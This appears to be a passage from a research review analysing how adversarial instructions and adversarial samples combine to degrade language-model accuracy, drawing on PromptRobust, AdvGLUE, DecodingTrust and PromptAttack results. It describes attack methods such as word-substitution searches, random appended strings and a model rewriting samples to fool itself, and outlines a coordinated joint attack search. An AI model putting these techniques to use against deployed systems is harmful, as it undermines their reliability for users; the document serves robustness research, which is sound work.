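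Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, ran a four-cell test with second-language English as one change and typos as the other. Both changes affected the same text, so it wasn't a test of instruction against sample, but the arithmetic is the same. They measured the interaction as

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{ESL}} + \Delta_{\text{Typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{Comb}}$$

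where each Δ is a loss from the clean score. A positive δ means that the combined loss is smaller than the sum. On MMLU, a set of four-option knowledge questions, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 69.2% on clean text. Second-language English cost it 20.6 points, severe typos cost 19.1, and the two together cost 26.9. The additive baseline is 29.5%, not far above the 25% that guessing would score, and the model actually got 42.3%.

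Liu and colleagues call this saturation. The guessing floor explains some of it, but probably not all, because the baseline corrected for guessing is still only about 38%. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more under the same two changes combined than the separate losses predicted.

### Why the best joint attack is never weaker

The best possible joint attack, in which one search covers both parts, does at least as much harm as the best attack on either part alone. Let D(δ, ε) be the number of wrong answers when the instruction has the change δ and the samples have the changes ε, one for each sample. Let 𝒞_P and 𝒞_x be the sets of permitted changes, both of which include 0, meaning no change. Then

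$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}_P,\; \varepsilon \in \mathcal{C}_x} D(\delta, \varepsilon) \;\ge\; \max\Big\{ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}_P} D(\delta, 0),\; \max_{\varepsilon \in \mathcal{C}_x} D(0, \varepsilon) \Big\}$$

An attacker who can alter both the instruction and the samples can also choose to alter only one, so the best joint attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on either part alone. For example, if the best attack on the instruction lowers accuracy to 60% and the best attack on the samples lowers it to 50%, the best joint attack lowers it to 50% or less.

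The inequality doesn't guarantee compounding. A joint attack that leaves exactly 50% satisfies it but adds nothing to the attack on the samples. The inequality is also guaranteed only for the true optimum, which a real search can miss, and only when the model, items and measure of harm are the same on both sides. A search that must append one of a fixed list of strings can't leave the instruction unchanged, so it may have to make a change that helps the model.

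If altering the instruction as well as the sample raises accuracy, so that A₁₁ is above A₀₁, the attacker would have done better to keep the clean instruction. This means the two alterations were not the best pair for that model. Each might still be the best on its own, because the search for a harmful instruction may have used only clean samples. The occasional rises that Zhu and colleagues saw in GPT-4's accuracy don't contradict the inequality, since nobody had optimised either part against GPT-4.

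### What a sound test needs

The four cells should contain the same items. If A₀₀ comes from one set of reviews and A₀₁ from altered versions of another, a difference in difficulty between the sets will look like an effect of the attack. Such a comparison must exclude AdvGLUE's handwritten items with no clean original.

Each cell also needs several instructions. With unaltered instructions, ChatGPT's accuracy on QNLI in PromptRobust averaged 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points between wordings. One clean instruction and one adversarial one could easily differ by that much by chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) tries to separate this kind of variation from task difficulty.

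Comparing the cells item by item reduces the noise considerably. For accuracy A on n items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy of 50% on 148 items, the size of AdvGLUE's public SST-2 set, is about 4 points. An interaction depends on four accuracies, each with its own error. If each cell in the worked example had a separate set of 148 items, the standard error of the gap from the additive baseline would be 7.7 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 15 points either way. The observed gap of 5 points would then be statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the interval to exclude zero, each cell would need at least about 1,350 items.

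With the same items throughout, a researcher can instead score each item as

$$d_i = s_{11,i} - s_{10,i} - s_{01,i} + s_{00,i}$$

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of d is the gap from the additive baseline, and most items contribute nothing to it. With 148 items in the proportions of Case 1, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. In Case 2 it is 3.2. Real answers also vary at random from one run to the next, so the gain will usually be smaller. For comparisons of two models on 164 coding questions, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that an unpaired test needs a difference of about 11 points, a paired test needs 8, and a paired test that averages several answers per question needs only 2 to 4.

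Repeated versions of an item don't count as new items. Miller found that standard errors could be three times too small if researchers ignored how items were grouped. AdvGLUE's RTE set probably has such groups, with several altered versions of each original. Similarly, testing ten instructions on the same 148 reviews doesn't produce 1,480 independent results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem with paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so that all versions of a question stay together.

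Finally, researchers should count unusable answers separately from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues describe a misspelled instruction that made a model answer "None of the above choices" to a sentiment question. If an instruction produces many such replies, the four accuracies are weak evidence of whether the model misread the samples. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six instruction wordings on six models and reported two format failures separately from accuracy. In one, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

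The scoring program can also introduce errors. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), rigid answer matching often marks correct answers as wrong because their form is unexpected, which exaggerates how sensitive models are to the wording of an instruction. Dropping unusable answers and computing accuracy on the rest doesn't fully solve this, because the model may give unusable answers to different items in each of the four cells, so the remaining items would no longer be the same across cells.

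## Why a second attack can wreck accuracy, add nothing or raise it

In their test of both attacks, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the AdvGLUE samples with a clean instruction and then with an instruction altered by each of PromptRobust's seven attacks. With the clean instruction, GPT-4 correctly labelled 63.5% of the film reviews. TextFooler's altered instruction cut this to 2.0%, while CheckList's random string raised it to 69.6%. A single mechanism is unlikely to explain both results. An altered instruction might stop GPT-4 from giving usable answers, change answers that were already wrong, or make GPT-4 favour one label. It might also do very little, because the search that produced it used a different model and different samples. Several of these effects can occur together, and telling them apart mostly requires the individual replies, not just accuracy figures.

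### Replies that match no label

A score of 2.0% on 148 reviews means three right answers. If GPT-4 had guessed at random between "positive" and "negative", it would have got about 74 right. Other simple response patterns would also have kept the score well above zero. The table shows the scores they would have produced on the four two-way tasks, based on GPT-4's accuracy with clean instructions and the label counts in AdvGLUE's public sets.

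| If GPT-4 had … | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessed at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| always given the rarer label | 49% | 41% | 50% | 43% |
| reversed its usual answers | 36% | 29% | 37% | 26% |
| given only unusable replies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Actual score with TextFooler's instruction | 2.0% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Reversed answers can't explain the collapse because reversal also turns wrong answers into right ones. GPT-4 mislabels about 36% of the adversarial reviews with a clean instruction, so swapping its labels would give about 36% accuracy. Reversal would produce a score of zero only if GPT-4 otherwise labeled every review correctly.

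Most of the replies were therefore probably unusable. If v is the share of replies that are usable and q is the accuracy on those, the score is A = v × q. If q is at least 50%, v is at most 2A, which would mean that at least 96% of the replies on SST-2 and 92% on QNLI were unusable. That assumption about q is plausible because GPT-4 stayed above 60% on all four tasks with a clean instruction, although adversarial samples can push a model below guessing, as they did with BERT.

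Whether a reply is usable depends on the scoring program. The code in *Basic Usage*, a tutorial for Zhu and colleagues' evaluation software PromptBench, converts "positive" to 1, "negative" to 0 and anything else to −1, which never matches a correct label. For classification tasks, PromptBench uses only the last word of the reply. The table applies these rules to possible replies to a positive review, all invented except "None of the above choices".

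| Reply | Last word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The sentiment is positive | positive | Right |
| Positive, because the reviewer enjoyed it | it | Wrong |
| This review is favourable | favourable | Wrong |
| None of the above choices | choices | Wrong |
| I would not call this positive | positive | Right |

The tutorial also limits replies to ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a longer explanation would be cut off mid-sentence, leaving a more or less arbitrary last word. A model that explains its answers could score zero even if it read every review correctly. However, the tutorial tests Flan-T5-large on ordinary reviews, and different rules may have applied to GPT-4's answers on AdvGLUE. The example commands in the code that Zhu and colleagues released in 2023 allow 20 tokens, and anyone adding a new model has to adapt the function that processes its replies.

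PromptRobust's error analysis describes BertAttack, CheckList and the semantic attack as causing wrong labels, and DeepWordBug as causing the incoherent reply "None of the above choices". That is nearly the opposite of what the GPT-4 scores suggest, since BertAttack reduced accuracy on the adversarial reviews to 0% and DeepWordBug slightly raised it. The analysis relies on individual cases and doesn't count how often each error occurred, so it shows that both kinds of error happen but not which one accounts for the collapses.

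GPT-4's accuracy on SST-2 was also 0% under the semantic attack, but perhaps only because the labels had changed. The word-by-word searches couldn't change the labels in an instruction, but the semantic attack used new instructions translated from other languages. If the labels in a translation were "favorable" and "unfavorable", GPT-4 could have followed it perfectly and still been marked wrong on every review. Reading the instruction would show whether this happened.

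Worked examples seem to protect models, as we would expect if altered instructions often keep them from identifying the task or the answer format. Across all the models and attacks in PromptRobust, the average drop rate was 33% to 34% without worked examples and 21% with three. On QQP, it fell from 43% to 16% for instructions that state the task. But worked examples helped just as much, in proportion, with translating United Nations documents, where the drop rate fell from 17% to 4%. Translation has no list of permitted labels, so the examples must do more than show which word to answer with.

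### Whether the collapse needs an adversarial sample

An instruction that makes GPT-4's replies unusable should do so on clean samples too. PromptRobust doesn't give clean-sample scores for individual instructions, but the spread in its results suggests that some did much more damage than others. On clean SST-2 reviews, altered instructions lowered GPT-4's score by an average of 24%, with a standard deviation of 38 points. The standard deviation would have been close to zero if every instruction had lowered the score by about 24%, and about 43 points if 24% of the instructions had reduced the score to zero and the rest had had no effect.

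The reported figure is much closer to this second, all-or-nothing pattern. On QQP, where the average loss was 16%, that pattern predicts a standard deviation of 37 points, and Zhu and colleagues report 38. So on these two tasks, most of the altered instructions probably did little harm while a few caused near-total failure, even though the samples were clean. The collapses in accuracy on adversarial reviews and question pairs therefore probably have little to do with the samples.

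RTE looks different. The altered instructions lowered GPT-4's score on clean samples by an average of 3%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points. PromptRobust has at most 84 altered instructions per model and task, so if even one had reduced the score to zero, the standard deviation would have been about 11 points. Assuming that Zhu and colleagues calculated it over individual instructions, none of them can have reduced GPT-4's score on clean RTE to zero. Yet with the instruction altered by TextFooler, GPT-4 got none of the 81 adversarial RTE items right.

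The two attacks may compound to an extreme degree, so that GPT-4 handles the altered instruction until the samples are adversarial too. Or the two tests may have used different instructions or processed the replies differently. The second explanation seems more likely, because the altered RTE samples differ in wording and difficulty, and it's hard to see why GPT-4 would fail on every one of them without a shared cause.

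### How a collapse hides the sample attack

When most replies are unusable, the effect of adversarial samples is almost impossible to see. Suppose an altered instruction leaves only 3% of GPT-4's replies usable, and that 96% of the usable ones are right on clean reviews and 64% on adversarial ones. Its overall accuracy would be 2.9% on clean reviews and 1.9% on adversarial ones. On 148 reviews, that is about four right answers against three, even though the adversarial samples lowered accuracy among usable replies by 32 points.

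A milder failure has a more subtle effect. If the same share v of replies is usable on clean and adversarial samples, and the instruction doesn't affect the accuracy of those replies, then

$$A_{10} = v \times A_{00} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{11} = v \times A_{01}$$

These scores match the multiplicative baseline exactly, because the instruction spoils the same share of replies whatever the sample is. With v = 80%, it spoils a fifth of them, so GPT-4's accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 76.9% on clean reviews and from 63.5% to 50.8% on adversarial reviews. The additive baseline would be 44.3%, so a researcher who used it would conclude that the attacks under-compound by 6.5 points, even though neither attack changes the other's effect.

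A model can score below chance even when its replies are usable. OpenCompass' *Prompt Attack*, a guide to running similar attacks in another evaluation toolkit, gives an example from WNLI, a task with two possible answers and 71 items. Changing "Assess the connection between the following sentences and classify it" to "Assess the attach between the following sentences and sorted it" lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 40.8%, or from 42 right answers to 29. Random guessing would give 29 or fewer about 8% of the time. The search can run through the dataset up to 100 times looking for the worst result, so 40.8% may just be an unlucky set of guesses.

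Besides counting the unusable replies in all four cells, researchers could repeat the test while forcing the model to choose one of the permitted labels. If GPT-4's score on adversarial reviews then rose from 2% back to about 64%, the instruction had disrupted only the format of its answers. If the score rose only to about 50%, GPT-4 was probably no longer doing the task.

### Errors that cannot happen twice

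When replies remain usable, the effect of a second attack depends on how many answers the first left correct. An altered instruction can only leave a wrong answer wrong or correct it. GPT-4 gets 4% of the clean reviews wrong and 36% of the adversarial ones, so an instruction that changes answers haphazardly has far more chances to correct a mistake on the adversarial set.

In a simple version of this idea, the altered instruction turns a share r of the answers into coin flips, regardless of whether they were right before. On a two-way task, a starting accuracy of q becomes

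$$q' = q(1-r) + \frac{r}{2}$$

The first term covers the unchanged answers, and the second covers the coin flips, half of which are right. If r is 0.3, an accuracy of 40% rises to 43%, because most of the replaced answers were wrong. An accuracy of 63.5% falls to about 59.5%. The change is r(1/2 − q), so coin flips help on average only if the model starts below 50%. For a task with three labels, like MNLI, the threshold is 33%.

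GPT-4 started above these lines on all five adversarial tasks, so coin flips could explain its gains only by luck. CheckList's string raised the number of right answers on SST-2 from 94 to 103. If the original answers were fixed and the string only caused coin flips, a gain of nine or more would happen less than once in 2,000 attempts, whatever the value of r.

Haphazard changes don't have to affect right and wrong answers equally, though. Let b be the share of right answers that the altered instruction breaks and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

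$$q' = q(1-b) + (1-q)c$$

The coin-flip model is the special case in which b and c both equal r/2. More generally, accuracy rises if c/b is greater than q/(1 − q), which is about 25 for GPT-4 on clean reviews but only 1.7 on adversarial ones. The same instruction can therefore lower accuracy on clean samples and raise it on adversarial samples, even if b and c are the same in both sets.

For example, suppose an instruction breaks 5% of right answers and repairs 25% of wrong ones. GPT-4's accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 92.3% on clean reviews and rise from 63.5% to 69.5% on adversarial ones, almost exactly the score that CheckList's string produced. Many other values of b and c also fit that score, including a string that breaks nothing and repairs 17% of the errors.

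c could plausibly be larger than b. The adversarial samples come from searches that stopped once a surrogate model changed its answer, so some of them may only just mislead GPT-4, and a small change elsewhere in the input might restore the right answer. But a small change should just as easily cause a wrong answer on samples that only just fail to mislead GPT-4. Unless the samples that only just succeed outnumber those that only just fail, b and c would affect similar numbers of items and accuracy would hardly change.

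Repeated runs on each review would show which explanation is right. A researcher could collect ten answers per review from GPT-4 with the clean instruction and ten with the altered one, then compare them review by review. Under the coin-flip model, reviews that GPT-4 had always labelled correctly would become unreliable about as often as reviews it had always labelled wrongly. If the corrected labels were mostly on reviews where GPT-4's answers had already varied with the clean instruction, the string would more likely have tipped a close decision.

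Overlapping errors are also a natural explanation for a second attack that adds nothing, but only if the altered instruction does real harm by itself. On the adversarial RTE items, GPT-4 got 60 answers right with a clean instruction, and five of the seven altered instructions left it within two answers of that total. Overlap is a poor explanation here, because altered instructions lowered GPT-4's score on clean RTE by only about 3%, so they caused few errors that could overlap.

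### What the attribution analysis shows

Zhu and colleagues suggest that appended text can sometimes direct a model towards the important words in an input. In their example, adding "and true is true" to an instruction increased the model's focus on "not_entailment", the correct label, and the model kept its focus on "minnow" and "duck", two key words in the sample. They don't name the model.

They call this focus "attention", but they measured it by attribution, which estimates how strongly the output depends on each word. One of their two methods uses gradients. For each token, it calculates how quickly the loss would change if the numbers that represent the token changed slightly. It then adds up the results for the tokens in a word to get the word's gradient g, and rescales the size of that gradient to a score between 0 and 1:

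$$s_j = \frac{\lVert g_j \rVert - \min_i \lVert g_i \rVert}{\max_i \lVert g_i \rVert - \min_i \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

The other method deletes each word in turn, as the attacks do when they rank words, but measures the change in loss instead of accuracy:

$$s_j = \big|\,\mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x);\,y] - \mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x \setminus w_j);\,y]\,\big|$$

Here x is the whole input, including the instruction, and x∖w_j is the input without the word w_j. Zhu and colleagues rescale these scores in the same way. The gradient method needs access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4, so the gradient results must come from another model.

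Both methods discard the direction of the effect. A high score for "not_entailment" means the loss is sensitive to that word, but the word could be pushing the model towards the right answer or away from it. Deletion has a further problem, because removing a label from an instruction takes away one of the permitted answers. The loss may then change a lot because the instruction no longer makes sense.

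The rescaling can also create an apparent shift in focus. Suppose the lowest raw score in an input is 0.2, the highest is 1.0 and the label's score is 0.4. The label's rescaled score is 0.25. If the altered instruction reduces the highest score to 0.6 and leaves the other two unchanged, the label's rescaled score doubles to 0.5. A chart would show the model focusing more on the label, although the label's raw score hadn't changed.

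A bigger concern is that Zhu and colleagues chose these inputs because the model answered them correctly with the altered instruction and wrongly with the clean one. When an altered instruction instead caused an error, they report that the model shifted its focus to the altered words. The analysis therefore links errors to a shift towards the added text and correct answers to a shift towards the label, but it doesn't show how to predict which shift a new string will cause. A fairer test would calculate attributions before looking at the answers, then check whether the attributions predict which answers change.

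The example also doesn't closely match GPT-4's largest gain. It uses StressTest's "and true is true" with an entailment question, whereas the gain came from CheckList's random string on film reviews. StressTest's text lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the same reviews to 50.7%. Zhu and colleagues describe the gain as consistent with their attribution analysis, but they analyzed clean samples, and a random string has no words like "true" or "not" that could plausibly point to a label.

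### A shift towards one label

Appended text might raise accuracy without improving the model's understanding. Language models that choose among labels often assign too much probability to one label, even when the sample gives no reason to. An altered instruction can change the strength of this bias, and if the change offsets the bias, accuracy goes up.

In a hypothetical test on 50 positive and 50 negative adversarial reviews, a model given a clean instruction labels 45 of the positive reviews and 19 of the negative ones correctly, for an accuracy of 64%. A random string then makes the model slightly more inclined to answer "negative", so it gets 40 positive and 30 negative reviews right, and accuracy rises to 70%. The string may only have moved the point at which the model switches from one answer to the other, without making it better at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

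Calibration partly corrects for such a preference. A researcher can give the model the instruction with a meaningless sample, such as "N/A", record the probability of each label, and divide the probabilities for a real review by these values. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% for "N/A" and 60% for a real review, the adjusted value is 60/70, or 0.86. For "negative", it is 40/30, or 1.33, so the corrected answer is "negative", although the model originally preferred "positive".

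Researchers could test the cause of CheckList's gain by calibrating GPT-4's answers with both the clean and the altered instruction. If the difference disappeared, a change in label preference would be the likely cause. Without access to probabilities, they could count correct answers separately for positive and negative reviews. A gain on one label and a loss on the other would suggest a shift in preference, while gains on both would suggest that the string had really helped.

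A model can also give an answer outside the allowed labels. In a test on IMDB film reviews, GPT-3.5 gave many "neutral" replies, though the only correct labels were positive and negative. AdvGLUE's garbled reviews could easily make such replies more common. Suppose GPT-4 answered "neutral" to 15 of the 148 reviews with a clean instruction, and the random string led it to choose positive or negative instead. Getting 60% of those right would add nine correct answers, so fewer unusable replies alone could explain the entire gain on SST-2.

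### Attacks made for other models

Neither the instructions nor the samples were made for GPT-4, so there was no particular reason to expect either to work on it, let alone both to work well together. Zhu and colleagues tested how well altered instructions transfer between four other models. The table gives the average drop rates for BertAttack, the strongest attack overall.

| Model under test | Instructions made for that model | Made for ChatGPT | Made for Flan-T5-large | Made for UL2 | Made for Vicuna |
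|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34% | – | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| Flan-T5-large | 21% | 5% | – | 5% | 5% |
| UL2 | 16% | 8% | 11% | – | 3% |
| Vicuna | 84% | 8% | −139% | −70% | – |

Leaving Vicuna aside, instructions made for another model always did less harm than those made for the model under test, and often less than half as much. Results vary widely around these averages, so the differences between individual cells may not mean much. We would still expect this general pattern from a search that exploits the quirks of one model.

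The −70% for instructions transferred from UL2 to Vicuna has a standard deviation of 318 points. Like the −139%, it is probably due largely to Vicuna's very low clean scores, which inflate any percentage change. With clean instructions, Vicuna scored only 21.1% on ordinary film reviews, so many of its replies were probably unusable before any attack. Strange wording could raise its score by getting it to answer with a label more often.

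CheckList's random strings hardly transferred between models. Except for Vicuna, every average drop rate in the transfer tests was between −1% and 1%. The worst of 50 strings for one model is probably an ordinary random string for another. This seems to have been true for GPT-4, since CheckList's average drop rate was 7% on ChatGPT and −2% on GPT-4. A small gain or loss on AdvGLUE is therefore not very surprising, although six points on SST-2 is larger than expected from these averages.

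The word-level attacks transferred to GPT-4 much better, as the drop rates on clean samples show.

| Attack | ChatGPT | GPT-4, with ChatGPT's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 14% | 3% |
| DeepWordBug | 8% | 2% |
| TextFooler | 32% | 18% |
| BertAttack | 34% | 27% |
| CheckList | 7% | −2% |
| StressTest | 6% | 3% |
| Semantic | 26% | 3% |

TextFooler and BertAttack often change what the instruction asks for, as with "calculate the address". Any model that follows such an instruction will do the wrong task, so the damage isn't specific to ChatGPT. GPT-4 could probably work out what an instruction with typos means, but that ability helps less when the instruction asks for something else.

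### When two changes cancel

Even attacks made for the right model might not fit together. Let δ be the change to the instruction and ε the change to a sample. The total increase in the model's loss on that sample can be written as

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(\delta, \varepsilon) = F(\delta) + G(\varepsilon) + I(\delta, \varepsilon)$$

F is the increase that δ causes when the sample is clean, and G is the increase that ε causes when the instruction is clean. I is the increase when both are present, minus F and G. An attacker who searches for the two changes separately maximises F and G but never measures I, which can be positive or negative. If it is negative enough, the second attack helps the model.

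A second attack can cancel the first in a model that matches images with captions. Such a model can represent the image and the caption as points in the same space and treat them as a match if the points are close together. Suppose a matching pair starts at the same point on a line, and the loss is the square of the distance between them. Altering only the image moves its point one step to the right, giving a loss of 1. Altering only the caption moves its point one step to the right, also giving a loss of 1. Using both altered versions together puts the two points in the same place again, so the pair matches perfectly and the loss is zero.

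If the attackers had coordinated, one could have moved the image to the right and the other could have moved the caption to the left. The distance would then be 2 and the loss 4, twice the sum of the separate losses. In the formula, F and G are both 1 in each case, but I is −2 when the attackers work separately and +2 when they coordinate. Measuring each attack alone therefore doesn't show which outcome to expect.

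A model doesn't compare an instruction and a sample as two representations, so cancellation on AdvGLUE would have to work differently. For example, one attack might alter a negative film review to look positive, while the other rewords the instruction in a way that makes the answer "negative" more likely. Each change would cause errors alone, but together they could bring some answers back to the correct "negative".

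Researchers could test for a poor fit between the two attacks by using the adversarial samples when they search for an instruction that lowers accuracy. The attack tool in OpenCompass changes only the instruction and works best with fewer than 1,000 items, so AdvGLUE's public sets are small enough. At 100 passes over the data, one search on the film reviews would take 14,800 queries. A researcher could search on half of the reviews and score the result on the other half, so that an instruction isn't rewarded for doing badly only on particular reviews. Altered versions of the same original would need to stay in the same half. If this instruction lowered accuracy much more on the second half than one found with clean reviews, the published GPT-4 scores would understate what a coordinated attack can do.

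## Other experiments that vary the instruction and the sample

Apart from the test that Zhu and colleagues ran on GPT-4, experiments tend to attack the instruction or the sample but not both. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT models on adversarial samples under several ordinary instructions. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) asked models to alter samples to fool themselves, and also varied the instruction. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked one part of a prompt at a time. *Brittlebench* includes a test with two alterations in the same input. None of these projects measured A₁₁, the accuracy with an adversarial instruction and adversarial samples together, but they offer evidence on the closely related question of whether the harm from altered samples depends on the instruction.

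| Study | Instruction | Sample | Cells it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three wordings, none adversarial | Ordinary and adversarial | A₀₀ and A₀₁, for each wording |
| Xu and colleagues | Four types of wording, none adversarial | Ordinary and adversarial | A₀₀ and A₀₁, merged into one success rate |
| Zheng and colleagues | One component attacked at a time | Mostly unaltered | A₁₀ |
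| *Brittlebench* | Mostly unaltered | Altered once or twice, with no search for errors | A₀₀, plus versions that match no cell exactly |

### Adversarial samples under three instructions

DecodingTrust tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's hidden test set, using three instructions for each task. The basic instruction stated the task briefly, and the detailed one explained it more fully. The third added a warning to the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a user's message. The warning said that an adversary might have added typos, grammar errors or synonyms, and that the model should try to ignore them.

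| Model | Instruction | Ordinary samples | Adversarial samples | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Basic | 87.6% | 78.2% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 83.7% | 74.8% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | With warning | 88.3% | 78.4% | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Basic | 79.1% | 67.4% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | 74.2% | 63.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | With warning | 78.5% | 64.1% | 14.4 |

Each loss here is the difference between the two averages. For two rows, Wang and colleagues print a slightly different loss that doesn't match their own averages.

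The detailed instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary samples by 3.9 points in GPT-4 and 4.9 in GPT-3.5, so it can stand in for a weak attack. The four averages for each model therefore allow a rough test for compounding. For GPT-4, the additive baseline is 74.3% and the multiplicative baseline is 74.7%, and the model scored 74.8%. For GPT-3.5, the baselines are 62.5% and 63.2%, and the model scored 63.2%. Both models match the multiplicative baseline almost exactly, so there is no sign of compounding.

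The cells in this test don't match item for item, because AdvGLUE's handwritten items have no ordinary counterpart, and averages over tasks can hide differences between them. But the pattern also holds on QQP, where the wording of the instruction mattered most. The detailed instruction lowered GPT-3.5's score by 24.4 points on ordinary question pairs and 25.8 on adversarial ones. With 422 pairs in the test set, a difference that small could easily be chance.

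The warning had mixed effects. For GPT-4, it reduced the loss on film reviews from 17.5 points to 12.9, but on QQP it turned a gain of 0.3 points into a loss of 3.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instructions did not significantly affect robustness. That is a fair description of the average, but less so of individual tasks.

In GPT-3.5, the warning made the loss larger, probably because it led to more unusable replies. With the basic instruction, 1.1% of replies to ordinary samples and 2.1% of replies to adversarial ones were unusable. With the warning, the shares were 2.6% and 9.8%, and this wider gap is more than enough to account for the extra loss. GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, and the warning to expect altered text may have made such replies more common.

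GPT-4 rarely objected in this way, but it sometimes called a sentence "neutral", which wasn't an option. With the basic instruction, only 0.24% of its replies to adversarial samples were unusable, so "neutral" replies are less likely to explain the six points that CheckList's random string added on SST-2, unless the clean instruction in that test led to many more of them.

GPT-4 also scored much higher with a clean instruction here than in the combined test, at 92% against about 71% on QQP and 89% against 74% on RTE. The combined test used different instructions and probably the small public sets, and it may have processed replies differently. Even with no attack on the instruction, the two QQP scores differ by about 21 points, which is more than many of the effects that people attribute to such attacks.

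GPT-4 still did the task with all three of these instructions. We can't infer much from an instruction that lowers the score by four points about one like TextFooler's, which left GPT-4 with almost no right answers.

### Stronger adversarial samples

Wang and colleagues built a harder set, AdvGLUE++, by running five word-level attacks against three open chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. These models choose a label by continuing a prompt, so the search measured how probable each label was given the whole prompt. The search changed only the sample, but the resulting samples were fitted to an instruction as well as to a model, unlike those in AdvGLUE.

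| Samples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 scored 23.1% on the question pairs made against Alpaca, far below chance. Fewer than 1% of its replies across the tasks were unusable, so on these pairs it was choosing a permitted label, but one marked wrong about three times out of four.

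Some of those labels are probably no longer right. Xu and colleagues found an AdvGLUE++ item in which "Euro-Disney is a theme park outside Paris" had become "euro-disney is a theme mungo outside genus". If an attack changes one of two equivalent questions this much, the questions no longer mean the same thing, and a model that correctly classifies them as different is marked wrong.

To limit such damage, Xu and colleagues applied AdvGLUE's rule that an attack may change at most 15% of the words, and they restored the original text of any sample that broke it. The success rate of AdvGLUE++ against GPT-3.5 then fell from 39.2% to 6.6%. The drop shows that most of the successes came from heavily altered text, but the 6.6% understates how well the remaining samples work, because every restored original counts as a failed attack.

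Their own method, PromptAttack, asks the target model to write the adversarial samples. The request has three parts:

- the original sample and its correct label
- the goal, which is to keep the meaning but make the sample fall under a different label
- one permitted kind of change, such as altering two letters, adding two characters at the end, or paraphrasing the sentence

In one case, GPT-3.5 added ":)" to a review that called the closing credits the only exciting part of a film, and then labelled the review positive.

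PromptAttack uses nine kinds of change. In its strongest version, the request also contains five examples of the change, and the attacker tries all nine kinds on each sample and keeps one that works. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. It is close to the drop rate 1 − A₀₁/A₀₀, but ignores originally wrong answers that the alteration corrects. PromptAttack's success rate against GPT-3.5 averaged 48.3%, compared with 25.5% for AdvGLUE.

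Most of that advantage seems to come from having nine tries. No single kind of change succeeded on more than 17% of items on average, which is below the success rate of AdvGLUE's samples. Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on default settings, so its answers probably varied somewhat between runs. If a harmless alteration had a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer by accident, at least one of nine would do so 37% of the time.

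The automatic filters let through some changes of meaning. One review said a film had virtually no interesting elements and called it a "triple-espresso endurance challenge". The altered version called the challenge "exhilarating", and GPT-3.5 changed its classification from negative to positive, which seems reasonable.

PromptAttack would suit a joint attack because it is fast. Xu and colleagues estimate that it takes two seconds per sample, compared with 50 for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++. A researcher could therefore repeat the attack with an adversarial instruction in place and check whether samples fitted to that instruction do more harm than samples fitted to a clean instruction.

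### Instructions with roles and worked examples

Xu and colleagues tested their samples with PromptRobust's four types of instruction. The table shows the average success rates over the AdvGLUE tasks, calculated from their results for each task. The PromptAttack rows use the version that tries nine changes without showing examples of them. Llama2-7B is a small open model from Meta.

| Target and samples | Task stated | Role given | Task stated, with worked examples | Role given, with worked examples |
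|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE | 25.0% | 23.7% | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5, PromptAttack | 44.9% | 42.7% | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama2-7B, AdvGLUE | 23.2% | 27.5% | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama2-7B, PromptAttack | 34.6% | 39.0% | 65.3% | 64.3% |

In GPT-3.5, the type of instruction hardly mattered, which agrees with the DecodingTrust results. Giving the model a role lowered the attack success rate only slightly there, and in Llama2-7B a role without worked examples raised it for both sets of samples. These figures don't support the suggestion by Xu and colleagues that a role could be a defence because it "always" lowers the success rate.

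Worked examples roughly doubled the attacks' success rates against Llama2-7B. Xu and colleagues guess that the extra text confuses such a small model. Llama2-7B may instead have mostly ignored the sample until the worked examples showed it what to do. A model that gives every item the same label never changes a right answer, so attacks on it have a success rate of zero and it looks perfectly robust. On QNLI, AdvGLUE's samples changed only 7% of Llama2-7B's right answers when the instruction just stated the task, and 58% when worked examples followed. Llama2-7B's accuracy on ordinary samples would help decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report only success rates.

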